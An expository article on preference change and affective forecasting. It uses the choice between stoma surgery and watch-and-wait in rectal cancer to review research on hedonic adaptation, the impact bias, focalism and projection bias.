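# Preference Change and Adaptive Preferences: Can People Know What They Will Want After an Outcome?

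## What a person predicts when choosing an outcome they have not lived through

Preference change is a change over time in what a person wants or values. Age and new information cause some of it, and a person's own choices can too. Someone who has a child or enters a religious order may come to care about things that meant little to them before. An adaptive preference is one that a person formed or altered in response to limited options, often under deprivation, as when a worker with no prospect of promotion stops wanting one. Economists, psychologists and philosophers study both because many practices treat people's choices as a guide to what is good for them. Doctors ask for consent, economists infer welfare from what people buy, and some theories of well-being hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. All of these run into difficulty when people cannot try an outcome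 before choosing it. They have to predict how they will respond to the outcome, which may itself change their response.

Rectal cancer can force a choice of this kind. When a tumour involves the muscles that hold the bowel closed, guidelines recommend removing those muscles along with the rectum. For the rest of the patient's life, waste then passes into a bag through a stoma, an opening in the abdominal wall (called a colostomy when it is made from the large bowel). Abelson, Gaetani and Hawkins (2025), in *Shared Decision Making in the Treatment of Rectal Cancer*, explain that chemotherapy and radiotherapy leave between 25 and 50 per cent of patients with no detectable tumour. These patients may be able to forgo the operation and have frequent examinations instead, an approach called watch-and-wait. In a large international register of such patients, the tumour grew back locally within two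 years in about 25 per cent, and the cancer spread to distant organs in 8 per cent. The review *A management of patients achieving clinical complete response after neoadjuvant therapy* describes a meta-analysis of 1,254 patients in which the odds of local recurrence were about eleven times higher under watch-and-wait than after radical surgery, while the odds of a permanent colostomy were roughly an eighth as high.

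Suppose a patient with no visible tumour must choose between surgery that leaves a permanent stoma and a riskier course that may avoid one. The patient has never had a stoma, so the choice depends a good deal on how bad they think living with one would be. Boyd, Sutherland and colleagues (1990), in *Whose Utilities for Decision Analysis?*, asked five groups to value life with a colostomy and used the answers in a simplified decision between surgery with a colostomy and radiotherapy without one. Patients with colostomies and physicians both gave that life a much higher value than patients without colostomies did. The expected value of each treatment changed substantially depending on which group's answers were used.

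### Four objects of prediction

"How bad would it be?" covers several questions. The patient may be predicting their circumstances, or what will happen to their body and their day. They may be predicting their feelings from hour to hour, which psychologists call affective forecasting. They may be predicting their satisfaction, or how they will judge their life as a whole. Or they may be predicting what they will want once they have the stoma, including whether they will endorse the decision that led to it.

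Circumstances are the easiest of these to describe in advance. The review *Ostomy-related problems and their impact on quality of life* lists gas, constipation, changes of clothing, difficulty with travel, sexual problems and worry about noise from the stoma. A patient can know about all of these problems in advance and still mispredict their mood. Colostomy patients report moods similar to those of people without colostomies, according to Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*. The usual explanation is hedonic adaptation, in which a changed circumstance affects feelings or satisfaction less over time. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic adaptation*, apply the idea to bad circumstances, such as imprisonment and disability, and to good ones, such as increases in wealth. A patient who correctly predicts the practical problems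 but infers years of misery from them is probably mistaken, though the typical size of such mistakes has to be measured.

In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) followed 71 patients for six months after surgery that left 30 with a permanent stoma and 41 with one that surgeons could later reverse. The groups did not differ in the bothersome symptoms they reported. On a seven-point scale, the permanent group's average life satisfaction rose from 4.06 to 4.52, while the temporary group's fell from 4.44 to 3.95, but that fall was not statistically significant. Few people would predict that the group with better prospects would end up less satisfied. The sample was small, and only 33 patients gave usable answers at both the start and the end, although the pattern held among them. The researchers did not measure mood from moment to moment, and they allow that the temporary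 group might have improved on that measure.

A stoma can still make some parts of life worse for patients who adapt to it. The trials in *Quality of Life in Rectal Cancer Treatments*, a systematic review, favour operations that spare the rectum or the sphincter. Abelson and colleagues, however, report similar overall quality of life after sphincter-sparing surgery and after surgery with a permanent colostomy. They found that patients with the colostomy did better on social and cognitive function but worse on physical function. A patient could therefore predict their overall satisfaction correctly but be wrong about the parts of life that contribute to it.

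It is harder still to predict what the patient will want. Loewenstein and Ubel asked colostomy patients to imagine that they had ten years to live and to say how much of that time they would give up to have normal bowels for the remainder. The median answer was 18 months, or 15 per cent of the time, even though these patients felt about as well as anyone else. So a patient who learns about adaptation and correctly forecasts a near-normal mood may be wrong to conclude that they won't mind having the stoma. Another patient might correctly predict wanting the stoma gone, but only because they mistakenly expect to be miserable.

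In *Preferences for treatment outcomes in rectal cancer* (Miles, Steele and colleagues, 2025), people in England chose between pairs of hypothetical treatments that differed in the risk of recurrence, five bowel symptoms and whether they left a stoma. Rectal cancer patients without a stoma would accept 16.3 percentage points of extra recurrence risk to avoid one, compared with 13.8 points for people who had never had cancer. The risks on offer ran from 1 to 16 in 100, so the patients without a stoma gave more weight to avoiding one than to the entire range of risk in the experiment. Among the 269 patients living with a stoma, whether a treatment left one did not significantly affect their choices.

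That result fits poorly with the 18 months. The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference, since an offer to trade lifetime for a cure draws attention to the stoma alone, whereas the choices in the English study also included six other features. In an earlier study, Bossema and colleagues also asked about lifetime. Patients with a permanent stoma would give up a median of 8 per cent of their life expectancy to avoid one, compared with 37 per cent among patients whose operation had spared the sphincter. Living with a stoma probably weakens the wish to avoid one, but it is less clear that it removes the wish. None of these studies followed the same people from before the operation to after it, so the difference between groups is only indirect evidence that any one person's preference changed. Only about a third of the patients invited to the English study took part, and they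 were mostly white and well educated, which may have raised acceptance of the stoma.

Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 195 colostomy patients, 100 of whom had since had the operation reversed. The former patients valued life with a colostomy far lower than current patients did, and about as low as members of the public who had never had one. The researchers suspect that the former patients were relying on a theory of how the colostomy had affected them instead of remembering it. If so, people may misjudge an outcome even after living through it.

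A patient may dislike the stoma every day and want it gone, yet not regret the surgery, because it lowered the chance that the cancer would return. Patients' values can also change, as well as their wishes. *Living with a Stoma* (2021) cites research in which patients came to appreciate parts of life that they had not considered before the operation. A patient who predicts only whether they will mind the bag leaves out whether they will regret the surgery and how their values may change.

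### Two meanings of utility

Economists have names for the two sides of this divergence. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) defines decision utility as the weight an outcome has in a decision, as shown by what a person chooses. It defines experienced utility as the outcome's hedonic quality, which is what Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" when he identified it with pleasure and the absence of pain. Experienced utility is therefore how good the outcome feels, or how good the person judges it to be, while they live it. The 18 months that colostomy patients would give up measure decision utility, while their near-normal moods measure experienced utility.

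Even someone who predicts perfectly how an outcome will feel may not prefer the outcome that feels best, because people want things that lie outside their own minds. *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy* (Adler, 2013) separates preference from experience for this reason. A parent, for instance, may want their children to be safe, not merely to feel that they are.

Suppose a patient with a permanent stoma says after some years that they no longer want it reversed. They may have learned something true about stomas that frightened newcomers do not know, or they may have formed an adaptive preference by ceasing to want what they cannot have. *Happily Hopeless* found that satisfaction rose only among patients with no prospect of reversal, which would fit either explanation. Philosophers disagree about which features of a preference's history or content should count against it, and neither a mood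 score nor a stated preference can settle that question.

### The argument for deference

A deference scheme is any rule, theory or system that takes a person's considered choice as settling what to do for them. The usual argument for one has three premises:

1. Knowledge: the chooser knows what the options are.
2. Prediction: the chooser can predict their own response to each option.
3. Standard: that response is the right measure of how good the option is for them.

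If all three premises hold, a person's considered choice is best for them, and nobody else has grounds to overrule it. (A separate argument says that people have a right to decide about their own bodies and lives whether or not they decide well. Errors of prediction do little to weaken that argument.) The premises need stating because the standard economic measure of welfare leaves them implicit. Loewenstein and Ubel point out that a measure based on choice assumes that whatever people choose makes them better off, so it cannot show when a choice was a mistake.

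Miles and colleagues note that patients who have the sphincter-saving operation often do not know beforehand that it can change how their bowels work, although more than 40 per cent have major bowel dysfunction a year or more later. Such evidence of ignorance weakens the knowledge premise, but the obvious remedy is better information, and the evidence gives no reason to distrust patients' judgement once they have it.

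A different kind of study can challenge the prediction premise by recording what people expect and later asking the same people what happened. Comparing patients with healthy people is not enough, since the two groups may differ in other ways or use the rating scale differently. The prediction error must also concern the relevant response. If what matters is whether patients will endorse their choice, showing that they misjudged their everyday mood is only weak evidence against the premise.

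Experiments alone cannot refute the standard premise, because it is a claim about value, but findings can make it harder to hold. One such finding would be that the outcome itself changes the response, so that the person has one set of preferences before and another after. Loewenstein and Ubel observe that it is then difficult to judge welfare by preferences without privileging one set over the other. Evidence that the later response arose only because the person had no alternatives, or that it leaves out things people care about, would also count against the premise. Kidney failure narrows what a person can do, and people may reasonably object to that even if their spirits recover. A policy based on mood alone could treat a rise in paraplegia as no loss. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that neither choice nor experience will serve as the sole measure of welfare and that policymakers will have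 to combine them case by case, though this leaves open who would decide how to combine them.

### Whether people choose what they think will make them happier

Much of the evidence against the prediction premise concerns happiness. This evidence bears directly on choice only if people choose what they expect to make them happiest. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) tested whether they do. The researchers surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. Across 13 hypothetical scenarios, they asked which of two options the respondent would choose and which would bring greater well-being. One scenario offered a job paying $80,000 with seven and a half hours of sleep a night or one paying $140,000 with six. Most respondents answered both questions,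 so the researchers could compare their choices with their own predictions.

Respondents chose the option they thought would make them happier 83 per cent of the time. The mismatches were mostly in one direction. In the Denver sample, 12 per cent chose more money even though they thought more sleep would make them happier, and 1 per cent did the reverse. In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, money had more influence on choice than on predicted happiness. The Cornell students also rated each option on eleven other aspects of life. With predicted happiness held constant, a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status each helped to explain what they chose, although predicted happiness remained by far the strongest single predictor.

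The students' choices differed from what they predicted would make them happier most often in the decisions that mattered most. The two conflicted in 5 per cent of answers about choosing an apple or an orange, and in 38 per cent of answers about following an interest or pursuing a practical career. Most of the students whose answers conflicted on the career question chose the practical career, even though they expected to be happier following their interest.

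Some psychologists would call these choices mistakes, because they think people rely on reasons that sound sensible, such as a bigger salary, and give their future feelings too little weight. The respondents mostly disagreed. Only 7 per cent of the students said that a mismatch between their choice and their predicted feelings was an error, though 23 per cent thought they might regret one. Their denial is not conclusive, since a person with a bad rule for choosing would probably defend it. Benjamin and colleagues checked whether weak self-control was to blame by asking what respondents would want themselves to choose, and other aspects of life still mattered when they used those answers instead. The gap shrank by about a third when one group made the choices and another made the predictions, which suggests that asking for both together exaggerates it. All the choices were hypothetical, and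 the study did not measure later experience, so it cannot show whether anyone predicted correctly.

Loewenstein and Ubel describe an experiment in which their team asked people to recall good and bad events from their own lives and consider whether the emotions had faded faster than expected. Afterwards, people gave higher ratings to the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg. The team also tested whether the exercise changed how much lifetime people would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid each of four conditions, including a colostomy. It made no significant difference for any of them. The exercise may have been too brief to change such weighty judgements, but Loewenstein and Ubel prefer the explanation that people care about their health for reasons beyond how they will feel. If so, a patient could learn that life with a colostomy would be happier than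 they had feared and still choose the riskier treatment without making a mistake.

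## Measuring how far predictions of feeling miss

Researchers test an affective forecast, or prediction of feeling, by comparing the feeling someone expects with the feeling that follows, both rated on the same scale. Ideally the same people give both ratings, but following them takes time, so some studies compare one group's forecasts with reports from another group that has already experienced the event. Many psychologists have concluded from such comparisons that people overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect their feelings, a tendency called the impact bias.

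### Break-ups, tenure and immune neglect

Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, reported six studies of the bias. In one, students at the University of Texas rated their general happiness from 1 to 7. The 194 who had never been through a break-up averaged 5.27, and their average prediction for two months after one was 3.89. But the 36 whose relationships had ended within the previous two months averaged 5.42. Students predicted the effect of a happy event much more accurately. Those without a partner predicted an average of 5.79 for six months into a relationship, and those who had been in one for six months or less averaged 5.91.

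The students who had been through a break-up were not a perfect match for those imagining one, because some had presumably ended the relationship themselves, whereas the forecasters may have pictured being left. Gilbert and colleagues therefore studied an event that almost nobody wants, failing to get tenure (a permanent university post). The 33 assistant professors who replied expected to average 5.90 over the first five years with tenure and 3.42 over the first five without it. Among people who had learned their result within the past five years, the 25 with tenure averaged 5.24 and the 7 without it averaged 4.71.

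The assistant professors did expect to recover. For the sixth to tenth years they predicted 5.65 with tenure and 4.97 without, close to what people at that stage reported (5.82 and 5.23). Their mistake was mainly about the early years. The size of that mistake is very uncertain, though, because the group that matters most had only seven people.

Gilbert and colleagues list six possible reasons for such errors and focus on one, immune neglect. People have many ways of making bad news easier to bear. Someone whose partner leaves, for example, may decide that the two of them were never well suited. Gilbert and colleagues call these habits the psychological immune system, and they think it works best when people do not notice it. If so, people will tend to leave it out of their forecasts and expect bad feelings to last longer than they do. Immune neglect should not affect forecasts of good feelings,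 which people have no wish to get rid of. The student forecasts fit this pattern, but the tenure forecasts fit it less well. People with tenure were also less happy in the first five years than the forecasters expected, so immune neglect cannot be the only cause.

Gilbert and colleagues tested this more directly in laboratory experiments, using setbacks such as unflattering personality feedback and rejection by a prospective employer. The experiments varied how likely people's ways of coping were to work. Participants predicted equally lasting distress whether coping was easier or harder. If they had taken their own coping into account, they would have predicted a faster recovery where it was easier.

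### Absolute and relative accuracy

A forecast can be too high and still be useful. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy using the example of someone whose positive feeling is usually 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. They forecast 80 for tomorrow but experience 60. Absolute accuracy is how close the predicted level is to the experienced level, and here the forecast is 20 points too high. Relative accuracy is how well predictions track experience, even if their level is wrong. This person correctly predicted that they would feel better than usual.

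Which kind matters depends on the choice. A person deciding between two jobs needs to know only which would feel better, and if they overestimate both by the same amount, they will still pick the right one. A patient deciding how much extra risk of cancer to accept to avoid a stoma also needs to know how bad living with one would feel, because overestimating this could lead them to accept too much risk. People can also rank options wrongly when they exaggerate how one would feel more than another. The Texas students would have made this mistake if they had stayed in a poor relationship because they overestimated how unhappy leaving would make them.

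Mathieu and Gosling (2012) reanalysed past studies with this distinction in mind. In Moeck and colleagues' summary, forecasts tended to be inaccurate in absolute terms but accurate in relative terms. Even the relative accuracy was modest, since *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) reports an average correlation of only 0.28 between predicted and experienced emotion across 16 studies. The square of that figure is about 0.08, so differences in what people predicted accounted for about 8 per cent of the differences in what they felt. Such correlations also usually compare different people who face the same event. They show whether the people who expect to be most upset end up most upset, and only indirectly whether one person can rank their own options.

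### Feelings about an event and feelings in general

Levine and colleagues argue that part of the apparent error comes from how researchers ask their questions. In a typical study, people imagine an event, such as their candidate losing an election, and predict how happy they will feel "in general" a few days later. When the time comes, the researchers ask how happy they are in general, without mentioning the election. People may understand the same wording differently each time. Having just imagined the defeat, they may think the researchers want to know how they will feel when it is on their minds. The researchers would then be comparing predicted feelings about the election with later overall mood, and would find an error even if every prediction was correct.

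People's feelings about an event can differ greatly from their overall mood. Levine and colleagues cite a diary study in which people's day-to-day emotions were no different a few months after the attacks of 11 September 2001 than a few months before. But when the researchers asked about the attacks themselves, the same people reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger.

Levine and colleagues think many participants were answering a different question from the one researchers intended. This objection is easy to confuse with focalism, the tendency to concentrate on one event when predicting one's mood and forget everything else that will affect it. People prone to focalism understand the question but still predict wrongly.

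A study of the 2008 US presidential election involved 394 students who favoured either Barack Obama or John McCain. Three weeks before the election, half the students predicted how happy they would be in general if Obama won, and half predicted how happy they would be about his winning. The wording made almost no difference to their predictions. On a nine-point scale, Obama's supporters predicted 7.43 for general happiness and 7.50 for happiness about the result, while McCain's supporters predicted 3.01 and 3.06.

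After Obama won, the researchers again divided the students at random between the two questions. Students who reported their general happiness showed the usual bias: Obama's supporters were less happy than they had predicted, and McCain's supporters were much less unhappy. The bias disappeared when the question was about Obama's victory. McCain's supporters felt about as bad as they had predicted, and Obama's supporters felt slightly happier than they had predicted. The correlation between prediction and experience was 0.89 for the question about the victory and 0.30 for the general one. The close match in average levels is better evidence for the objection than the 0.89 correlation, because the correlation combines both camps and students needed little self-knowledge to foresee that the winning side would be happier about the result.

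Levine and colleagues put the general question to another group of students, this time about the 2012 election, and then asked what they thought it meant. Three-quarters said they thought it was about how they would feel when the result came to mind. These students predicted more intense happiness than those who had understood the question as intended.

If misreading the question inflates the bias, clearer wording should shrink it. Levine and colleagues tested this on students awaiting an exam grade. One group answered only the usual general question about their happiness. A second group first predicted how they would feel about the grade itself and said whether it would affect their overall mood, which made clear that the general question was not about the grade. Most students got a lower grade than they expected. Among these students, the first group had predicted a general happiness of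 4.42 and reported 6.36, an error of 1.94 points. The second group had predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03, an error of 0.63 points.

The extra questions therefore removed about two-thirds of the error. The rest may be a real mistake about mood, although some students probably still misread the general question. In a similar group, 39 per cent took it to be about the grade even after the extra questions.

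### The dispute over the combined evidence

Levine and colleagues also combined the results of 84 studies with 9,870 participants. They expressed each study's error as an effect size, Hedges's g, which is the difference between average predicted and average experienced emotion divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's ratings vary. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The overall figure was 0.55, so people typically predicted stronger emotion than they experienced. It varied a good deal with what the researchers asked afterwards and when they asked it:

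| Question about experienced emotion | Timing | Average overestimate (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general | After a delay | 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.95 |
| Feelings about the event | After a delay | 0.37 | −0.04 to 0.78 |
| Feelings in general | Immediately | 0.16 | −0.03 to 0.36 |
| Feelings about the event | Immediately | −0.01 | −0.28 to 0.26 |

We would expect this pattern if the objection were correct. Right after an event, people are still thinking about it, so even a general question about how they feel picks up their feelings about the event. The bias is clearly large only where people had time to think about other things and the question did not remind them of the event.

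Levine and colleagues point out that the other three averages do not differ significantly from zero, but this does not show that people predict well. The figure of 0.37 comes from only seven studies, and its confidence interval extends from no bias to a bias nearly as large as the one for general questions. That row also comes closest to what a person choosing an outcome may want to know, which is how they will feel about it later.

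Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who had both worked on the 1998 studies, criticized the meta-analysis in 2013. *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2013) summarizes their main points and replies to them. Wilson and Gilbert objected that the meta-analysis omitted studies that went against its hypothesis, got the direction of some effects wrong, and included experiments designed to reduce the bias, which would lower the averages. Leaving those experiments out raised the figure for questions about the event after a delay from 0.37 to 0.53. Recoding several studies raised the figure for immediate questions about the event from −0.01 to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most disputed studies. By their figures, people overestimate their feelings about events as well as their general mood.

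Some of the disagreement is about how to classify particular events. In a study of students' spring holidays, participants overestimated both their good and their bad feelings. Wilson and Gilbert counted the holiday as a good event for forecasts of good feelings and as a bad event for forecasts of bad feelings, so both errors counted towards the bias. Levine and colleagues call this selective, because many other events in the meta-analysis also produce mixed feelings and Wilson and Gilbert did not treat those the same way. They add that even with the recoding, the bias is still significantly larger for general questions asked after a delay than for immediate questions about the event.

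The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a delay. In one of the 1998 experiments, people read a newspaper article about a child's death, answered a couple of questions about how well written and absorbing it was, and then rated their feelings. Levine and colleagues classified this as a delayed rating. Wilson and Gilbert thought that was absurd because readers would obviously still be thinking about the child.

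Levine and colleagues tested this in a new experiment. Forecasters read a summary of such an article and predicted how bad the full version would make them feel, averaging 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Readers who rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, those who first answered the questions about the writing averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93. A short distraction therefore made the forecasts look much less accurate. Even the immediate ratings were somewhat lower than the forecasts (g = 0.29). That difference was not statistically significant, but an experiment with about 90 people in each group could easily miss a small bias.

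Wilson and Gilbert also suggested that focalism might explain why people misread the questions. People who expect an event to dominate their thoughts might therefore assume that the question is about the event. Levine and colleagues found little sign of this. Students who rated the election as more important were no more likely to misread the question about it. In the exam study, students with the extra questions expected to think about their grade about as much as the other students did, yet they made smaller errors. Neither check is conclusive, since an event's importance is only a rough guide to how much someone focuses on it.

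The points on which the two sides agree matter more to a person making a choice than the points they dispute. Levine and colleagues accept that people overestimate how much events affect their overall mood and how long the effect lasts, but deny that this makes forecasts a poor guide. Years after losing a child, parents may feel much as they did before except when they think about the death, but that is no reason for them to worry less about their other children's safety. How bad an outcome feels when people think about it can be a good reason to avoid it. However, someone considering a stoma may also want to know what an ordinary day would be like, which depends on how often they would think about the stoma.

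### Intensity, frequency and duration

In the United States, final-year medical students rank the residencies (hospital training programmes) they would like to join, and a central service matches them to one. Researchers in California asked 178 of these students, after they had submitted their rankings, to rate separately how much they had relied on predictions of how intensely they would feel happy or unhappy about the result, how often they would feel that way and how long the feeling would last. The students said they had relied most on intensity. For happiness, its average rating was about one point higher on a nine-point scale than the ratings for frequency and duration.

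The students predicted the intensity of their happiness more accurately than its frequency or duration. Before learning their match, they forecast their happiness on an evening in the following week, then reported it when that week came. The average error, ignoring direction, was 0.89 points for intensity and 1.12 for frequency, both on nine-point scales. It was 1.62 points for duration, which they rated as a share of the day from 0 to 10.

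These errors are larger than the average bias because some students' overestimates cancel others' underestimates. The students predicted an average intensity of 7.64 and experienced 7.53, a difference of only 0.11, but a typical student was off by nearly a point. For frequency and duration, even the averages showed a small but significant overestimate. The close averages in the election study may also hide larger individual errors.

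These students were mostly predicting how they would feel about good news. Just over half got their first choice, and 95 per cent regarded their match as a positive outcome. The lower a student had ranked the programme they ended up with, the less accurate their forecasts tended to be, a concern because people most need accurate forecasts when things may go badly. The forecasts also covered only a single evening, not the years of training the students were choosing.

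Three months into their residencies, students who had forecast the intensity of their happiness more accurately were more satisfied with their programmes, but so were students who had forecast its frequency less accurately. These results are weak evidence that good forecasting leads to good choices, and all the forecasting measures together with programme rank explained only 8 per cent of the variation in satisfaction.

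### Forecasts of ordinary days

Moeck and colleagues studied how well people predict everyday feelings, rather than their reactions to unusual events such as elections, exams and residency matches. For a week, 209 adults in Australia rated their emotions from 0 to 100 nine times a day, when prompted by their phones. Each evening they also rated the day as a whole and forecast their feelings for the next day.

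The average errors in these next-day forecasts were small. People overestimated positive feeling by 2 points compared with their end-of-day ratings and by 3 points compared with the average of their ratings during the day. Their forecasts of negative feeling did not differ significantly from their end-of-day ratings but were 6 points higher than their ratings during the day.

Forecasts of negative feeling were worse for the whole week. At the start, people predicted an average rating of 39.7, but their ratings during the week averaged 23.7, 16 points lower. When they looked back at the end of the week, they rated their negative feeling at 31.6, which makes the error about half as large. Moeck and colleagues suggest that people draw on memory both when they predict and when they look back, so the two ratings may share the same distortions. The forecasts were therefore more accurate for someone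 who wants to remember the week as pleasant than for someone who wants to feel good from hour to hour.

People can have small average errors without being able to tell one day from another. Someone who predicted their usual mood every evening would have an average error close to zero without knowing anything about the day ahead. Moeck and colleagues therefore also compared each person's forecasts with that person's own average. For positive feeling during the day, the within-person slope was 0.26, so when someone forecast a day 10 points better than their average, it turned out about 2.6 points better. A slope of 1 would mean the day turned out the full 10 points better, and a slope of 0 would mean the forecast did not help predict how the day would differ from others.

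In the earlier example, a person whose usual level is 50 forecasts 80. With a slope of 0.26, the best guess for how they will actually feel is about 58. They are right to expect a better day than usual, but only about a quarter of the improvement they expect will happen. Random variation in how people use the scale explains some of this gap because it flattens the slope. Moeck and colleagues estimated the reliability of the daily forecasts of positive feeling at 0.70, and a rough correction for this unreliability would raise the slope only to about 0.37.

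Forecasts were more accurate about differences between people. People who generally forecast more positive feeling than others also generally felt more of it, with a slope of 0.83. They seem to know their own temperament fairly well, but this is of limited use for choosing between options because a person takes the same temperament into each.

Moeck and colleagues conclude that people are "reasonably accurate at affective forecasting in everyday life". That fairly describes average levels of feeling, and people also do better than chance at predicting which days will be better or worse. But they greatly overestimate how much those days will differ, and anyone deciding how much to give up for a better outcome relies on the size of the difference.

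People did better when they predicted their feelings about a particular event. In a second study, each morning for two weeks, 69 local college students and Stanford University alumni named the thing they were least looking forward to and predicted how it would make them feel. In the evening they reported how it had made them feel. On a five-point scale, they overestimated their negative feelings by 0.16 and underestimated their positive feelings by 0.15. The within-person slopes were 0.48 for negative feeling and 0.61 for positive feeling, about twice as steep as the slopes for predictions about a whole day. This fits the argument that people predict their feelings about an event better than their general mood, although the sample was small and the evening question also referred directly to the event.

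Most events that people dread on an ordinary morning, such as a difficult meeting or a tedious chore, are probably of a kind they have been through before. They can draw on that experience, and they learn by evening whether they were right. A patient deciding about a stoma has neither advantage, so small errors in predictions about ordinary days are weak evidence that the patient's prediction will be as accurate.

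## Finding the causes of a wrong prediction

An assessor who doubts a forecast needs to know why it might be wrong, because some causes make forecasts too pessimistic and others make them too optimistic. A patient who imagines life with a stoma and forgets everything else that life will contain is probably too gloomy. A patient who feels well on the day they agree to a gruelling treatment may be too hopeful. Immune neglect, in which people overlook their own ways of coping, can explain only excessive pessimism about bad events.

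### Forgetting the rest of life

Focalism is the tendency to overestimate how much one will think about an event afterwards. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of football fans picturing how they will feel after a big win. The fans think about the game and leave out their work deadlines and the car that needs repairing. Focalism can make people overestimate how long both good and bad feelings will last.

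In *Focalism*, Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) asked 88 football fans at two rival universities in Virginia to predict their general happiness after a match between their teams. About half the students first completed what the researchers presented as a separate study, in which they estimated how many hours they would spend on things like classes, meals and studying on a day shortly after the match. Compared with the other students, they expected to think less about the match over the following days and expected the result to affect their happiness less.

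Those milder forecasts were probably more accurate. In a later season, 263 fans at the same universities were no happier on the Monday or Tuesday after a win than after a loss. Some of them listed what they had thought about that day, and only 3 of their 283 answers mentioned the weekend's match.

A smaller study followed 27 fans from forecast to outcome. Those without the diary predicted that a win would leave them 1.43 points above their usual happiness on a nine-point scale, but the day after their team won they were 0.14 points below it. Those with the diary predicted 0.08 points above and were 0.54 below. The average error was 0.62 points with the diary and 1.57 without it, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The evidence that the diary changes forecasts is stronger than the evidence that it makes them more accurate.

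The diary might work because other activities take people's minds off the event, or because those activities cause feelings that cancel out the feelings about the event. To separate these explanations, Wilson and colleagues asked 73 students to imagine a fatal accident in space. A diary that listed only neutral activities, such as cooking, moderated their forecasts about as much as one that included pleasant and unpleasant activities, so distraction alone seems to be enough.

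Most of these forecasts answered questions about happiness in general, so the dispute over how people understand such questions applies to them too. Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, avoided this problem by asking separately about an emotion's intensity, its frequency and the event's effect on mood. In experiments, they traced errors about frequency to changes in how often people thought about the event, as focalism predicts, and errors about intensity to changes in how important the event seemed. So focalism is a better reason to doubt a patient's prediction that they will be upset all the time than a prediction that they will be very upset when the bag leaks.

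An assessor might suspect focalism when someone can describe the event at length but not the rest of the day, or expects to think of little else. But some conditions do continue to occupy a person's attention. Coleman (2022), in *Affective forecasting*, argues that depression often does, which leaves less room for adaptation, whereas many physical disabilities do not.

### Giving too much weight to what differs

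People can make a similar mistake about a lasting condition, such as where they live. When they focus on one part of a life while judging the whole, they give that part too much weight. Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, call this the focusing illusion. They surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in California and two in the Midwest. Some students rated their own life satisfaction, and others rated how satisfied a student with their values and interests would be at one of the other universities.

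Students in California and the Midwest rated their satisfaction with their own lives on a scale from −5 to +5. After adjustment for differences such as ethnicity, the ratings in the two regions differed by only 0.01 points. But Midwestern students predicted that life in California would be 0.57 points more satisfying than life in the Midwest, and Californian students predicted a gap of 0.64 points.

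The students were right that Californians liked their weather more. Californians rated their winter weather about four points higher than Midwesterners rated theirs. But students in both regions considered climate less important to their well-being than job prospects, money or their social lives. They gave it slightly more importance when rating someone in the other region (3.28 out of 5) than someone in their own (3.06). The expected difference in satisfaction with winter weather could statistically account for the whole predicted gap in life satisfaction, but so could the expected difference in cultural opportunities.

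None of the students moved, so the study does not show how moving would have changed their satisfaction. Ratings of life satisfaction may also miss some benefits of a good climate. Schkade and Kahneman think people rarely consider the climate when they rate their own lives. If so, Californians could enjoy many more pleasant afternoons without reporting greater satisfaction, and a student who moves for the sunshine itself may not be making a mistake.

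Schkade and Kahneman also asked 119 students about the moods of people with paraplegia. Students who had never known anyone with the condition estimated that 43 per cent of moods were bad and 32 per cent good. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative put the figures at 20 and 53 per cent. One explanation is that people who don't know anyone with paraplegia judge what it is like to have had it for years by imagining becoming paraplegic, when the change would take up most of their attention.

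People under the illusion explain their choices mostly by how the options differ and neglect what the options share. Coleman describes a study of undergraduates who were about to receive places in different dormitories. They expected the buildings' physical features, which varied a lot, to affect their happiness more than the social life there, which varied less. But when the researchers asked them directly, the students recognized that social life mattered more. An assessor can look for the same mismatch between what a person says is important in life and the reasons they give for a particular choice.

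### Projecting present tastes onto the future

People also expect their future tastes to be closer to their present tastes than they turn out to be. This error, called projection bias, depends on the person's state when they make the prediction. For instance, a hungry shopper may buy food for the week as if they will be equally hungry every day.

In 2003, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, gave the bias a mathematical form. They let an outcome's utility depend on the person's state, meaning anything that alters their tastes, such as hunger or how used they are to an illness. The evidence suggested to them that people usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. If so, predicted utility must lie somewhere between the outcome's utility in the future state and its utility in the present state. The simplest way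 to express this is a weighted average:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state

The weight α runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the person predicts correctly, and at 1 they assume that their tastes will not change at all. Subtracting the true future utility from both sides gives the error:

error = α × (utility in the present state − utility in the future state)

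The error therefore grows with the size of the change in taste, and there is no error if tastes stay the same.

Suppose life with a stoma would be worth 80 out of 100 to a patient who had grown used to it, but only 40 to the same patient as they are now. If α is 0.5, the patient predicts 60, which is 20 points too low. If the alternative treatment is worth 70, they will reject the stoma even though it is the better option. If α were below 0.25, they would still underestimate life with the stoma but would choose it, because they would predict more than 70.

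The same formula can also describe people who are too optimistic. A student who does not smoke might value a day without cigarettes at 80, but would value it at 30 once addicted. With α at 0.5, the student predicts 55 and underestimates how hard it would be to stop. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that using a single α for all states is a simplification, since someone might predict the effects of thirst better than those of addiction.

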